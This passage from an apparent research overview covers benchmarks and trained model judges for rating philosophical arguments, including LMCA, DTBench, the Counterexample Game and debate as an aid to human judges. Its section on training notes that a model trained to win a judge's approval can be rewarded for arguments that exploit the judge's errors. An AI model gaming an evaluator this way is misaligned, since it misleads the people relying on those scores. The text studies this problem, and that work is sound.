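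### Scoring a judge of arguments

Judging an argument relies even more on the model. The main test of this ability is LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), the larger version of the collection of rated critiques described in the section on philosophy. Cooper and colleagues report that it contains 560 position texts, 1,461 arguments against them, and 2,140 expert ratings. A model rates the same arguments, and its score depends on how well its overall ratings follow the experts'.

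Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, explains that the score is a correlation multiplied by 100. A correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. It is 1 if they do so in perfect proportion and 0 if knowing a number in one set doesn't help predict its counterpart in the other. The table gives invented ratings of four critiques.

| | Critique A | Critique B | Critique C | Critique D | Score |
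|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | |
| Lenient model | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 100 |
| Muddled model | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.30 | About 0 |

The muddled model gives the same average rating as the experts, but it rates the wrong critiques highly. The lenient model's ratings correlate perfectly with the experts' even though it gives a terrible critique 0.50, because the difference between any two of its ratings is half the difference between the experts' ratings. Correlation is a good measure for picking the best of several arguments, but a poor one for deciding whether a single argument is good enough to publish.

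Because the experts' ratings are noisy, even an ideal judge would score only about 85. Cooper and colleagues estimated this from how closely the experts agreed, including on about 50 arguments that four to six people rated independently and then discussed for seven or eight hours in total.

### One person's judgement

One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated 1,445 of the 1,461 arguments. If the total of 2,140 ratings counts each person's rating of an argument once, other people supplied about 695. That is too few to give half of the arguments a second rating, so the "expert average" for most of them is Cooper's rating alone.

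A high score therefore mostly means that a model agrees with one careful person. If she undervalues some kind of objection, a model loses points for valuing it correctly. A model would also lose points for having a different but defensible view of what is central to a position. But one main rater can apply the criteria consistently, which a crowd of raters might not.

On the arguments that several experts rated, the experts agreed with one another much more than they agreed with models, which suggests that Cooper's ratings aren't merely her personal taste. But the experts worked on the same project and used the same detailed instructions, so philosophers from another tradition might agree with them less. The test would be stronger if some of those philosophers rated a few hundred of the arguments.

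The ratings aren't fully independent of models either. Cooper and colleagues wrote in 2025 that their main rater rechecked the ratings where she disagreed most with the strongest model judges. This is a sensible way to catch mistakes, but it might also move some of her ratings towards the models' and make the models look slightly better than they are.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

Cooper and colleagues combine LMCA with two other tests to make the Conceptual Reasoning Index. LMCA counts for 60% of the index, and the other two count for 20% each. ACCoRD tests whether a model's stated probabilities and preferences are consistent, and DTBench covers decision theory, the study of what it is rational to choose.

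DTBench has 407 multiple-choice questions about unusual decisions, in which someone can reliably predict what the model will do or the model has to deal with near-copies of itself. Caspar Oesterheld, who has published on decision theory, created most of them, and Cooper checked every answer. Another 130 questions ask about a model's attitudes, such as what it recommends in Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a reliable predictor has put a large sum in a closed box only if it expected the player to leave a second, smaller prize behind. Philosophers disagree about whether to leave the smaller prize ("one-boxing") or take both, so these questions don't count towards the score.

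Guessing gets 40% on the scored questions, as Epoch AI reports, and Claude Fable 5 got 98%. The best scores on LMCA and ACCoRD are still well below their ceilings. Models seem much better at reasoning about a strange case with an agreed answer than at judging how good an objection is.

The index runs from 0, for random guessing, to 100. Its estimated ceiling follows from the weights:

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

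On 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 (±2.1). Models released since then may do better. Cooper and colleagues loosely expect LMCA scores to start to level off near the ceiling around August 2027 if the trend continues. A model at that ceiling would rate arguments about as well as these experts could recognise. It might still write poor ones, because the index doesn't yet test how well models write arguments.

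### Training a better judge

In the 2025 version of the dataset, the arguments written by models are disproportionately weak, and the long arguments written by the researchers are almost always strong. A judge could therefore do well by recognising who wrote an argument, without understanding it. This risk is greater when developers train a judge on the ratings, because training reinforces any pattern that predicts them.

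*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an attempt to do this with Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small model. The model reads a critique and assigns a probability to each digit from 0 to 9 without writing out any reasoning. Its rating is the average of the digits, weighted by those probabilities. If 7 and 8 each have a probability of one half, the rating is 7.5. Training moves the probabilities towards the expert's rating and the digits near it, so that small errors are penalised less than large ones.

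The researchers trained and tested the model on five divisions of the data, and each time it improved on critiques it hadn't seen. On average it closed about half the gap to the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The improvement came mostly from critiques the expert rated almost worthless (0.1 or below). The table shows the results for one of these divisions.

| Nearly worthless critiques | Number | Average rating before training | Rated 0.9 or above before training | Rated 0.9 or above after training |
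|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by models | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Written by people | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

Before training, the judge gave top marks to about 17 of the 58 bad critiques by models and about 4 of the 42 by people. The trained judge may have learned to give lower marks to writing that sounds like a model's. To test this, the researchers reworded the critiques, and the trained judge kept its advantage. They also translated them into Mandarin, where the trained judge did worse than the untrained one in two of the five divisions. They tried longer training on only one division, where it reduced the ranking error from 0.111 to 0.053 in English and from 0.098 to 0.055 in Mandarin.

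The rewriting test rules out the simplest concern, that the judge had memorised particular phrases, but it can't rule out cues that survive a rewrite. For example, weak critiques might typically open with a stock objection and then list consequences, a pattern that would remain after paraphrase or translation. The researchers acknowledge this limitation. A harder test would use strong and weak critiques that have the same length and structure and differ only in the step that makes the argument work.

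They hope to use such judges to train models that write arguments, and they expect this to be difficult. During training, a model will produce many kinds of argument, and the reward will reinforce whichever ones the judge scores highly, including any that score well because of the judge's mistakes. A judge can therefore be accurate on the critiques people have collected so far and still fail on critiques from a model trained to get high scores from it.

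### A judge that accepts too much

The trained judge was originally too lenient, and the same fault appears in the Counterexample Game, in which models attack and repair definitions. Five human experts rated 60 counterexamples from the game and accepted 32% on average, while Claude Opus 4.5, acting as judge, accepted 60% of the same set.

Drucker and Mahowald compared the model's verdict on each counterexample with the verdicts of all five people, for a total of 300 comparisons. The model and the person disagreed in 108 of them, and in 96 of those the model accepted a counterexample that the person rejected.

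By a standard measure of agreement that corrects for chance, the model agreed with the majority of the experts at 0.42, while pairs of experts agreed with each other at between 0.10 and 0.38. These figures alone don't show that the model could replace one of the experts, because nearly all its errors are in the same direction, toward calling counterexamples good, while the experts' disagreements partly cancel out when several of them vote. A researcher who used the model to count good counterexamples would report about twice as many as the experts would. Drucker and Mahowald therefore treat the model's figures as upper limits.

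The experts tended to write short, intuitive verdicts, such as "seems totally fine", and often admitted doubt, while Opus 4.5 almost always quoted a clause of the definition and explained what was wrong with it. When it accepted make-believe without rules as a game, it appealed to "developmental psychologists, game theorists, and ordinary usage", although four of the five experts rejected the case. The more detailed reasons here accompanied the less reliable verdicts, so a reader shouldn't automatically prefer the longer explanation.

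### Errors that writer and judge share

In that comparison, Opus 4.5 was judging its own counterexamples. A model's training affects both what it tends to write and what it accepts as correct. If the training data often mentions Hume's is-ought passage alongside the naturalistic fallacy, the model may write that Hume used that term, and another model with similar training may accept the claim for the same reason.

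A second judge helps less when it tends to miss the same errors as the first. Suppose each of two judges misses 20% of the errors in a text. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 4% of the errors (0.2 × 0.2). If they always miss the same errors, the figure stays at 20%. Real pairs of models probably fall in between.

The Counterexample Game can't show how much of the leniency comes from a shared blind spot, because no other company's model judged the same 60 items. The results for the trained judge are some evidence of a shared blind spot, since before training it overrated bad critiques by models more than equally bad ones by people. But the researchers had used model judges to help select the model-written critiques, so the collection may contain an unusual number that fool such judges. Rewording a critique barely changed its rating, even before training. If the rewrites really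 changed the style, the untrained judge was probably responding to something in the content.

Some evidence suggests, however, that models can find faults in text written by models. In the study of AI agents that wrote research papers, a separate copy of the model found many of the faults that human reviewers found, including the most serious fault in one paper. Models also often preferred an authentic period text to their own weak imitation. Spotting a fault can be easier than avoiding it, for models as for people, so checking with a second copy is useful, though its approval doesn't prove that the text is correct.

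A different model may help more. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) had 12 openly available models compare pairs drawn from 1,271 arguments on 20 debate topics. The best model agreed only moderately with human judges (0.49 after correcting for chance). Other models agreed with the judges about as well, but their agreement with the best model varied widely. Some of them therefore seem to make different mistakes, which a useful second opinion requires. One paid member of the public judged each comparison, so the study doesn't show which model an expert would trust.

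Asking the same model again is a much weaker check. In the same study, models changed their verdict in fewer than 7.75% of cases over three runs. A model that gives the same verdict three times may be making the same mistake each time.

### Critiques as help for a human judge

If a model's criticism helps a person reach a better verdict, the model's own verdict matters less. A reader who doesn't know Hume can't easily tell that the student's answer is wrong, but if a model points out that the quoted sentence isn't in 3.1.1, she can search the text and confirm it in a minute.

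Many philosophical criticisms can't be tested so easily. A reader without philosophical training might accept a bad counterexample and give up a sound definition. Drucker and Mahowald note that having one model criticise another's work has improved results in various other fields. They add that this assumes a critic that can reliably identify errors, and the critic in their game often couldn't do so.

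Another proposal is debate, in which two models argue for opposite verdicts and a person decides between them, in the hope that a false claim will be easier to expose than to defend. This should help with the student's invented quotation, since the opposing model could ask for the page number. Debate is poorly suited to deciding whether rule-free make-believe is a game, because each side can keep producing sensible reasons. And if both models make the same error, such as crediting Hume with naming the naturalistic fallacy, neither will point it out.

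LMCA and the Counterexample Game measure agreement between models and experts, which doesn't show whether critiques or debates improve people's judgement. A direct test would give people essays with known errors and ask them to judge some alone, some with a model's critique and some after a debate. It should also include sound essays, because a critique that makes readers suspicious of everything would help them find errors but also lead them to reject good work. The model's wording should vary too, because the earlier study with 300 people found that how a model phrased its disagreement was related to how well it corrected their beliefs.
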